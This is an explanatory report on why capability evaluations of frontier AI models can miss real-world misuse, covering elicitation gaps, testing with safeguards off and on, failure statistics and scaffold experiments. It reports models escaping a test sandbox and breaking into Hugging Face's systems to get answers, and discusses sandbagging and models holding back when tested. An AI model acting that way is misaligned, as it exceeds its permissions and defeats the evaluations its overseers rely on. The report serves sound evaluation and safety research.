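# How capability evaluations of frontier AI models can miss real-world misuse

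## What a capability evaluation measures and what counts as misuse

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when someone tries to get its best performance. Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, run these tests before release, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. This report is about evaluations of tasks relevant to serious harm, mostly breaking into computer systems and making chemical or biological weapons.

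Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm. This definition excludes some alarming events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the test's answers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the incident as a combination of dangerous capability and misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers did not intend). The incident was not misuse, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but it is evidence of what they could do.

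### The forms of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of capability evaluation. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of virology questions that include images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 on this test, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Such a result is good evidence that a model has knowledge, but only weak evidence of anything else. Question sets can also become less useful over time. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, explains that this happens when test material leaks into the training data and inflates the scores, or when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them.

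In an agent task, the model is given tools and must use them to reach a goal. The usual cyber version is a "capture the flag" exercise, where the model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers equip their models differently for these exercises, so the scores are hard to compare across companies. The model is also told exactly what to find, which a real intruder often does not know. A cyber range is a larger, simulated computer network where the model must string many steps together and adapt as it goes. Ranges are more realistic, but they may contain no defenders.

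In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model however they like. They find things that a fixed test would miss, and they disagree. When Anthropic asked chemists to rate from 0 to 4 how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, two put it on a par with a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. The last form is a controlled trial in which one group of people works with the model and another with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference between the groups' results measures uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the tools they already had.

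The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts assessments by the argument a developer wants to make from the results. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model with an older one it has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, the developer infers that the new model is no riskier. This kind of assessment takes days and suits models well behind the frontier.

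A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model gets people past a step that experts think stops most attackers, such as practical laboratory work. The conclusion is unreliable if the experts picked the wrong step. It can also be wrong if an attacker combines two models that cover each other's weaknesses, since testers usually examine one model at a time.

A threat simulation assessment runs a large part of the harmful scenario from start to finish with safe stand-ins. For example, novices might attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model. The Forum regards this as the most direct measure of risk widely available, but it is very expensive, and a null result may only mean that the study had too few participants to detect an effect.

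### From test to release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model and must decide whether to sell access to it. The developer's safety team starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, for what, and where they would get stuck without the model's help. For example, the team might choose a criminal group with basic skills that wants to take over a company's network.

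The team cannot attack a real company, so it needs a proxy task, a safe substitute that requires the same abilities. It builds a cyber range that resembles a corporate network. At first, the model takes over the network in 1 attempt out of 10. A tester sees in the logs that one tool kept crashing. The team repairs it, gives the model more time, and writes a better scaffold (the code and tools around a model that let it plan, act, check results and try again). The model then succeeds in 4 attempts out of 10.

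The same model produced both scores. The work that changed the result is called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what a tester obtained from a model and what someone else could obtain from it. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically manage, and to leave a margin because outsiders often find better techniques in the months after a release. The right size for that margin is hard to determine, and a test result limits what an attacker could obtain only under a formal condition that needs separate discussion.

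Whether 4 in 10 is too many depends on the threshold, the level of capability at which the developer has committed to add safeguards or hold the model back. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. Meta's list begins with the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. Anthropic's wording was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks. None of the thresholds in the collection is a test score, and the Forum concedes that words like "significant" leave developers to use their judgement. Two careful teams could therefore disagree about whether 4 in 10 on a range without defenders meets a threshold. Developers can also change the wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was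 revising its framework after a model called Astra came near the company's critical cyber threshold.

Anthropic sets numeric thresholds for some individual tests. It counted any score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company treats the model as able to significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists such work requires. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this, citing weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

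The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this kind of reasoning too loose. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the successor model's system card, he called such decisions "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, though he thought the decisions mostly come out right and agreed with this one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy, a reporting standard under which developers state what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how they elicited the model's performance, and which safeguards were active during the test.

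A developer can still release a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards for release. Safeguards here are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop a model from giving harmful help. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement in its November release, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The developer of the imagined model might well do the same.

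### Capability, compliance, uplift and harm

"The model can take over a corporate network" is a claim about capability, and the 4 in 10 result is evidence for it. Several other claims sound similar but need different evidence.

Whether a model complies when a customer asks it to attack a network depends on its refusals and the filters around it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capability from propensity, the tendency to use a capability, and says developers have to assess both. It also warns that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. In one of its examples, a system gave bomb-making instructions in response to an unusual form of request, and researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

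What a particular person can achieve with a model depends on their expertise as well as the model's capability. Anthropic's red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 made optimistic plans, got quantities wrong by an order of magnitude, and revised its answers readily when challenged. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors, while other users carried them forward. The same model, with the same score, can therefore help a specialist much more than a novice. It can also help a specialist less, since they may already know everything the model can tell them.

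Harm also depends on the actor's other resources. CSIS describes the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible as a gate, and everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, materials, staff, access and skill, as a ladder. A model can add rungs by supplying a laboratory plan or writing propaganda, but the actor still needs a laboratory or an audience that trusts the author. A model can supply far more of the ladder in cyber operations, where the whole job happens on computers, which is a reason to expect test scores to track harm more closely there than in biology. Trials support this to some extent, since novices with a model have written better protocols on paper while a separate laboratory trial found no significant effect on finished work.

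### Testing with safeguards off and on

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. With safeguards off, the model produced working exploits (code that turns a software flaw into control of a program) in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built from since-repaired flaws in the Firefox browser. When safeguards are on, Fable 5.1's filters catch such requests and, on most interfaces, pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1's cyber performance nearly the same as Opus 4.8's, and reports no separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1.

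Both results are correct. The result with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary customer gets today. The other estimates what becomes available if the safeguards fail, someone steals the weights, or the developer grants looser access. Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use subjects such as virology. A test of the earlier filters would have been out of date within weeks, whereas a test of the model without safeguards would still have held. The latter test mattered because in June Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers, even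 though it placed the model below its higher biological threshold.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both kinds of result. Their reasoning runs through the possible combinations:

| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What follows, according to Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
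| No dangerous capability | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release in any form, including as downloadable weights |
| No dangerous capability | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses reliably | May be fit for release through the developer's own servers, not as downloadable weights |
| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

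If a developer publishes only refusal rates, readers can't tell the top row from the third, and the difference matters a great deal if the weights leak.

As a demonstration, the study applied the scheme to four models from 2024. It estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions and compliance with 39 openly dangerous ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70 to 75% on capability, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10 to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% on capability and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%, and both complied about as rarely as o1. With a capability limit of 60%, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any release, while o1 was fit for release behind OpenAI's own interface. With a limit of 80%, all four models pass on capability. The verdict depends on the limit chosen, and the study gives no reason for either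 figure.

The models are long out of date, and 39 questions is a small sample. The team also had no access to versions without safeguards, so it had to estimate capability with questions too mild to trigger a refusal. Bowen and colleagues present the study only as an illustration of the reasoning, and it works well as one.

Turning off a model's safeguards for testing may not remove all of its refusals. Anthropic ran much of its biology testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse, but that version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was insignificant. Testing with reduced safeguards can also be dangerous. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards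 so that the company could test their cyber abilities fully.

### How a test can mislead in either direction

A test can understate later misuse in three ways. Under closed access, where the developer controls the model, outside testers may get a weaker or more guarded version than the one approved users or a determined attacker can reach. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, people can retrain it or give it better tools after the test. Finally, a model may be able to raise its own performance, for example by writing its own scaffold, so that an unskilled user gets more from it than the testers did. This is called self-elicitation.

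Tests can also suggest more misuse than occurs. The Frontier Model Forum notes that question sets and isolated tasks leave out obstacles such as restricted materials and specialised facilities. It adds that participants in even a realistic trial start with a clear goal and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find alone. Anthropic's Firefox test similarly ran without the browser's process sandbox, a layer of defence that an attacker would still have to defeat on a real user's machine.

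## The argument for when a test result limits what an attacker can do

A test result limits what attackers can do with a model only if the testers got at least as much out of the model as the attackers could. To put this formally, take one model and one task. Call any complete way of using the model on that task a method, and write s(m) for the performance that method m produces, such as the share of runs that succeed. Let T be the set of methods the testers tried and A the set of methods open to attackers. The test underestimates what attackers can do when

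*max s(m) over all m in A > max s(m) over all m in T*

The elicitation gap is the left side minus the right side. If this gap is zero or negative, those attackers can't score higher on that task than the testers did.

Testers need only one method that performs as well as the attackers' best, not every method in A. For example, if retraining the model for the task beats every possible prompt, a team that retrains it can ignore prompts. Testing ten thousand prompts without retraining may still produce a weaker result than attackers could get.

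Five things determine which methods are in each set. Access is what a person may do with the model: send prompts to the public version, use a version without refusals, or retrain the weights. Skill determines which permitted methods the person can think of and carry out. Tools include the scaffold, other software and other models. Time means both working days and computing hours. The number of attempts matters because running a model 500 times and keeping any success is a much stronger method than running it once.

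Usually neither set contains the other. A government institute may have expert staff and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but only three weeks for testing. A criminal group has the public version and less skill, but it can keep trying for a year and use any technique that others publish in the meantime. The attacker's set, A, also differs between kinds of attacker, so the same score may be an upper limit on what a lone novice can do but greatly underestimate what an intelligence service can do.

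Testers can leave out many of the methods available to an attacker. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues list five ways an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help: repeat the attempt, allow more steps per attempt, have the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, train the model on its own successes, and have it redesign its workflow. They compared this list with seven earlier cyber evaluations, including system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic and a joint report by the British and American government institutes. Five of the seven had used repeated attempts, and two had varied the number of steps. None had used any of the other three methods.

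Developers can at least show how their results depend on effort. OpenAI's preview system card for GPT-5.6 plots scores against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does on a problem. If the curve is still rising where the testers stopped, A probably contains something better than what they tested.

### What a run of failures proves

Even for a single method, testers only ever see a sample. Suppose a model fails all 10 attempts at a task. If its true success rate per attempt is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 10 failures is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

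*(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26*

Ten straight failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time. They practically rule out a model that succeeds half the time, which would fail ten times in a row in only about one test in a thousand. The same reasoning applies when some attempts succeed. For the imagined developer's model, which took over a network in 4 of 10 attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 70% with the current scaffold, and a better scaffold could raise it.

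If the true success rate is 2% per attempt, a tester who makes 10 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98^10). An attacker who makes 500 attempts with the same model and scaffold has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.98^500).

Putting the two calculations together shows how many failures a tester would need before the result says much about a persistent attacker:

| Attempts by testers, all failures | Highest success rate per attempt still allowed (95% limit) | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
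|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 14% |

To show that the attacker's chance of success is at most 10%, testers would need about 14,200 failures in a row, which is 28 times the number of attempts the attacker makes. Few teams could run that many attempts at a task that takes hours.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies a bound that Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised in 1983 to safety tests. A tester who wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model with a true harm rate of 1% needs 299 clean trials, which is feasible. Rare harms are harder to test for. Kaur compares a risky model with one that produces harm half as often. If the risky model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials fail to halve the odds that the model under test is the risky one.

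Using better methods is a more efficient remedy than making more attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled campaign draws harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failure of such a campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, taken from a fixed list that triggers harm once in a thousand tries. Testers would learn nothing from a campaign that succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, however high its success rate. Kaur also distinguishes how often one procedure brings out a harmful output from whether any procedure could. The formal condition concerns whether any procedure could, and for rare outputs, more failures with the same procedure provide very little evidence about that.

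These figures all depend on the attempts being independent, which they often are not. The 2% may be an average over dissimilar targets. If the model always succeeds against one target in 50 and never against the others, 500 attempts at one randomly chosen target still have only a 2% chance of any success. Wei and colleagues found that extra attempts brought diminishing returns, as one would expect from a mixture of easy and impossible tasks. They also saw agents get stuck on one idea and keep repeating the same command.

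The target may also change between attempts. Wei and colleagues call an environment stateful if it keeps a trace of what the attacker did, as a login page does when it locks the account after several failures, so the attacker may get only one real attempt. A file on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful, because the attacker can restore it and try again as often as they like. Attackers can turn some stateful problems into non-stateful ones by building a copy of the target, improving the agent on the copy, and then attacking the real system once. An evaluation that gives an unpractised agent a single attempt would then underestimate what the attacker can do, even though the real attack is also a single attempt.

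Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can tell which ones worked. A hacker usually can, because the attack either gets in or does not. Someone following a model's laboratory plan may not learn that it was wrong until much later, so 500 different plans are worth far less to that person than 500 attempts at a program are to a hacker.

Dependence between failures can also mislead testers. If a model detects that it is being tested and holds back, all ten failures have the same cause and in effect count as one observation.

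### Whether testers can stay ahead

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success in a test proves the model can do at least that much, but a failure proves little, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have reached a model's best performance. More training, a new scaffold or a different way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. The paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, cites a security test on which the same model's score rose from 5% to 71% after another team built a better scaffold.

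Barnett and Thiergart nevertheless think that evaluations could in principle assess misuse, because misuse depends only on what people can get out of a model. This requires testers to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, across every route to harm attackers might take. If such testers cannot do harm with the model, nobody else is likely to. The main advantage Barnett and Thiergart suggest for testers is greater access to the model. Testers may have a version without safety training, or permission to retrain it for a dangerous task, while attackers have neither.

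Open weights remove this advantage. Anyone who has the parameters can remove the refusals and retrain the model, so attackers are on "essentially the same footing" as the testers. A gains every kind of access that T had and keeps growing after the test ends. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so Barnett and Thiergart say that a developer whose safety argument rests on special tester access must also protect the weights. They thought determined states could already steal them.

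State attackers are a problem for this argument even when the model's weights are secure. A tester can plausibly outdo an amateur, but an intelligence service may have more money and expertise than any evaluation team, and the extent of its abilities is secret. Barnett and Thiergart add that such a service could do the job itself, so it might not use the model unless the model offered new abilities or large savings through automation. In cyber operations, that exception now looks more important than their general point, because Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 turned known browser flaws into working exploits in nearly every attempt.

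Strictly, testers need only match attackers. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, promise to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk. The chapter also covers some of the things that define T. Evaluation teams should have the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs that lower the score. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

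It is hard to verify, though, that testers have matched the effort of an unknown attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also aims for the effort of a motivated bad actor, but concedes that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, including whether testers' efforts match attackers'. The median overall score was 18%. The study graded written commitments, so a company may do better in practice than its score suggests.

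### Clymer's bounding adversary

Josh Clymer is more optimistic about upper limits in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. He sees setting an upper limit as the purpose of a capability evaluation. The developer replaces the person or model it does not trust with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in cannot cause the harm, neither can the person or model it replaces.

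He distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for a person who might prompt, scaffold or retrain the model for a harmful purpose. In the notation above, this concerns whether T contains a good enough method. Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the chance that the model itself performs better in real use than in the test, because something about real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. This concerns whether s(m) stays the same after the test.

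The human side of the argument compares the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. In Clymer's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model and is probably more skilled. The team is weaker than the whole open-source community, but it can read about any better technique that community publishes as soon as the terrorists can.

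This argument assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Real deployments change, so Clymer proposes that developers repeat the evaluation at intervals and respond if the score rises dangerously. They can do this only while the model remains secure on their own servers. If the weights are public, the stand-in would have to represent years of work by the entire machine-learning research community, and he doubts that a developer could produce one.

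The model's own behaviour is harder to bound. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only version. If a model is generally reluctant to do harmful things, helpful-only training will reveal that reluctance and probably remove it. But a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on only a few important tasks and continue to do so after this training. Developers can respond by training the model on the dangerous task itself. This should work if the training penalises underperformance, but it may fail if people cannot demonstrate the task as well as the model could do it, or if they have too few examples. Clymer did not think that the models of the time could sandbag so selectively, but developers have to reassess this for each new generation.

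Clymer disagrees with Barnett and Thiergart less than their conclusions suggest. All three want testers who can outdo attackers, and all three lose confidence when the weights are public. Barnett and Thiergart consider every attacker, including states, and every route to harm. Clymer specifies the kind of attacker and the date, and so makes a narrower claim, such as "no lone terrorist could do this with the model this month". That claim seems defensible for a well-guarded model.

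The number of people on each side is still only a rough guide to whether testers or attackers will get more out of the model. The gap depends on the single best method on each side, and 100 contractors may all miss a trick that one outsider finds. Attackers also buy and sell methods. If a skilled criminal builds a scaffold and sells it, a novice can use a method they could never have built, so the red team should compare its skill with the seller's.

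### What a lower bound means for a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a position close to Barnett and Thiergart's. OpenAI says its tests try to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could get from the model. Testers use the strongest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that hardly ever refuses, and they retrain the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving.

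A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it cannot by itself show that the model has not. Suppose the threshold is a 60% success rate on the simulated corporate network. Leaving sampling error aside, a measured 65% shows that the model has crossed it, since better methods could only raise the score. A model that scores 40% might still cross it with better methods. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this objection, arguing that the tests are meant to find an upper limit and that a developer can get one by adding a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of the gain from better elicitation. The 2025 framework mentioned no such buffer. With a 10-point buffer, the model that scored 40% stays below the threshold, but with a 25-point buffer it does not.

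The decision therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody measures directly. The European Commission's code requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, and it suggests the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one guide. Developers could look at how far outsiders have surpassed earlier test scores. But a margin big enough to cover a jump like the one from 5% to 71% would put almost any capable model over the threshold.

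An easier proxy task provides some margin without a numerical estimate. If a model fails at the simple parts of an attack, a new scaffold would have to improve it a great deal before it could carry out the whole attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes evaluations of this sort, which can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though a pass does not establish that it has. The framework repeats the lower-bound statement and adds safety margins. In it, OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

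OpenAI followed this rule with Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that preliminary tests and expert assessments could not rule out critical cyber capability. The company paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it extended monitoring to all of the model's agentic uses, including training and evaluation. In September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, so the cautious reading of the undecided result was correct. But the rule will sometimes burden a harmless model with safeguards. As models get closer to a threshold, more results will be undecided.

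### Predictions for the three routes

Under closed access, the gap should be large when outside testers can only briefly use the guarded public version, while attackers can get past the refusals or obtain looser access. It should shrink when testers can switch off refusals, retrain the model and work for weeks, while attackers face filters, usage limits and account bans. If this account is right, wider tester access should raise scores, especially on tasks that the guarded version refuses. If testers with full access do no better than testers who only send prompts, access is not limiting the test.

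A gap under closed access should also stay manageable over time, because the developer can rerun the evaluation with newer methods and change the safeguards or withdraw the model. These measures don't help if someone steals the weights.

For an open-weight model, the gap should be widest when the developer tested only the released version and attackers can easily add what it lacks. Attackers may find this easy if the model has the relevant knowledge but refuses to use it, or if good training data and tools for the task are easy to find. The gap should also grow after release, as people publish better methods that work on a model nobody can withdraw. It should be narrow if, before release, the developer retrained the model for the dangerous task with more skill, data and computing power than any likely attacker has. It should also be narrow if the model lacks knowledge that attackers cannot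 easily supply, or is too weak for better tools to help much.

Even if an attacker can get much more out of an open-weight model than its tests showed, the model may add little danger if a stronger one is already available for download. The European code uses similar reasoning when it exempts a model from its security commitments if a more capable one can be downloaded.

Self-elicitation makes the attacker's own skill matter less, so a test based on the assumption that attackers are unskilled will underestimate what they can do. The effect should be largest where the model can automatically check whether it has succeeded and repeat the task from the same starting point, and where the attacker can pay for long runs. Wei and colleagues argue that much of cybersecurity meets these conditions. The effect should be small where feedback is slow or ambiguous, as in much laboratory work, or where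 the attacker gets one attempt and has nothing to practise on.

Testers can also let the model improve its own scaffold during the evaluation. If they give it as much computing time as an attacker would have, most of this gap should disappear. Barnett and Thiergart thought, with little confidence, that future models might need less scaffolding because their training would already make them good at long tasks. Elicitation gaps would then shrink with each generation, for both skilled and unskilled users. If models instead get better at finding improvements that their testers did not look for, the gaps should grow, and should be largest between short tests with a fixed scaffold and long runs in which the model can change it.

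## Experiments on how testers' effort and access change the result

Researchers can measure part of the elicitation gap by keeping a model fixed and changing only what people do with it. The more that extra effort raises the score, the more a tester who stops early misses and a patient attacker might find. Most of these experiments use harmless tasks such as coding, mathematics and general research questions, so they show how scores respond to effort but are only indirect evidence of how dangerous a model is.

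### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or letting it choose among several of its own answers. Different papers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks. To compare them, the review converted each improvement into the extra training compute (computing power) that would have had the same effect. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the technique. Then estimate C′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches that score without the technique:

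*compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C*

In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked one. This pair outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method improved performance by at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute.

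Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the training they required usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Many groups that can't afford to train a frontier model could afford to improve one by this much on a particular task. A test of the model without these techniques would then measure a weaker system than the one an attacker uses.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often narrow. Training a model on examples of people following instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on tests of following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests.

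In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the developer's and the tester's contributions to a model's performance separately. It used 195 fairly easy agent tasks, mostly coding, system administration and question answering. Before OpenAI's further training, GPT-4 solved 5% of them (±2 points). The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6 points) with the same simple scaffold. That improvement was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

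METR then tried to improve the agent. It rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and had the model propose eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose among the eight. The score rose to 38% (±6), but the gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

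The real headroom may have been larger. METR could retrain GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which offered limited training, and it did not try several obvious techniques. Few of the tasks were dangerous, and OpenAI had probably spent less effort on skills relevant to misuse, which would leave outsiders more room to improve them. However, METR included some groups of tasks only after seeing an agent succeed on them, which tends to exaggerate the differences between agents.

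The same study found that two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. A tester can therefore lower a score by accident, and one who starts with a poor setup can gain much more by improving it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2 by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason before it answered.

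### Whether the gains have lasted

Models have changed a great deal since then, and developers now train them for long agent tasks, but extra effort still raises some scores. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models released between April 2025 and April 2026 much larger token budgets than usual. A token is a short piece of text, and the budget limits how much a model can read and write during a task. When a model reached the limit of how much text it could handle at once, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

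| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
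| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages for Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath each have a spread of more than 10 points, and the FrontierMath sample included only 12 problems. The small gain on TerminalBench may understate the effect of a larger budget, because the usual budget was already close to the extended one and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

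The cyber results matter more for misuse. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a 32-step cyber range, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing a large share of the steps. Even these budgets were usually too small to reach the best performance this simple method could produce.

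With large budgets, newer models generally solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a test with a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate each new generation's abilities by more than the last.

The team also measured how much it helps a model to know whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, and 9 points when it was not. Even the 9 points overstate the gain for a user without the answer key, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and that user would not know which one to pick. As argued earlier, repeated attempts help attackers most when they can tell which ones worked.

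Scaffolds have less consistent effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using assistant tasks that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One was a simple loop in which the model thinks, acts and looks at the result. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points.

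Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, while the scaffold changed GPT-5.5's score by only 4 to 6 points. Barnett and Thiergart's guess that future models will need less scaffolding therefore fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.7.

The 28-point difference excludes runs damaged by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gain. Starace turned off every model's reasoning mode to save money, which an attacker would have no reason to do. Nobody knows whether the differences would be as large with reasoning on.

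In February, METR (2026) found no clear gain from the scaffolds that companies sell with their models. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by measuring models' time horizons with each. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than METR's scaffold did in 50.7% of statistical resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than METR's scaffold did in only 14.5% of them.

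Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the estimate. This may be because products like Claude Code and Codex suit work in which a person checks in now and then. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

Scaffolds also affect cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed leaderboard results for 18 models, most of them run with both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. On some benchmarks, however, switching to the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The specialised scaffolds may also be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work elsewhere. A hundredfold saving would matter for misuse even if the best possible score stayed the same, because a group that could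 afford 5 attempts could then afford 500.

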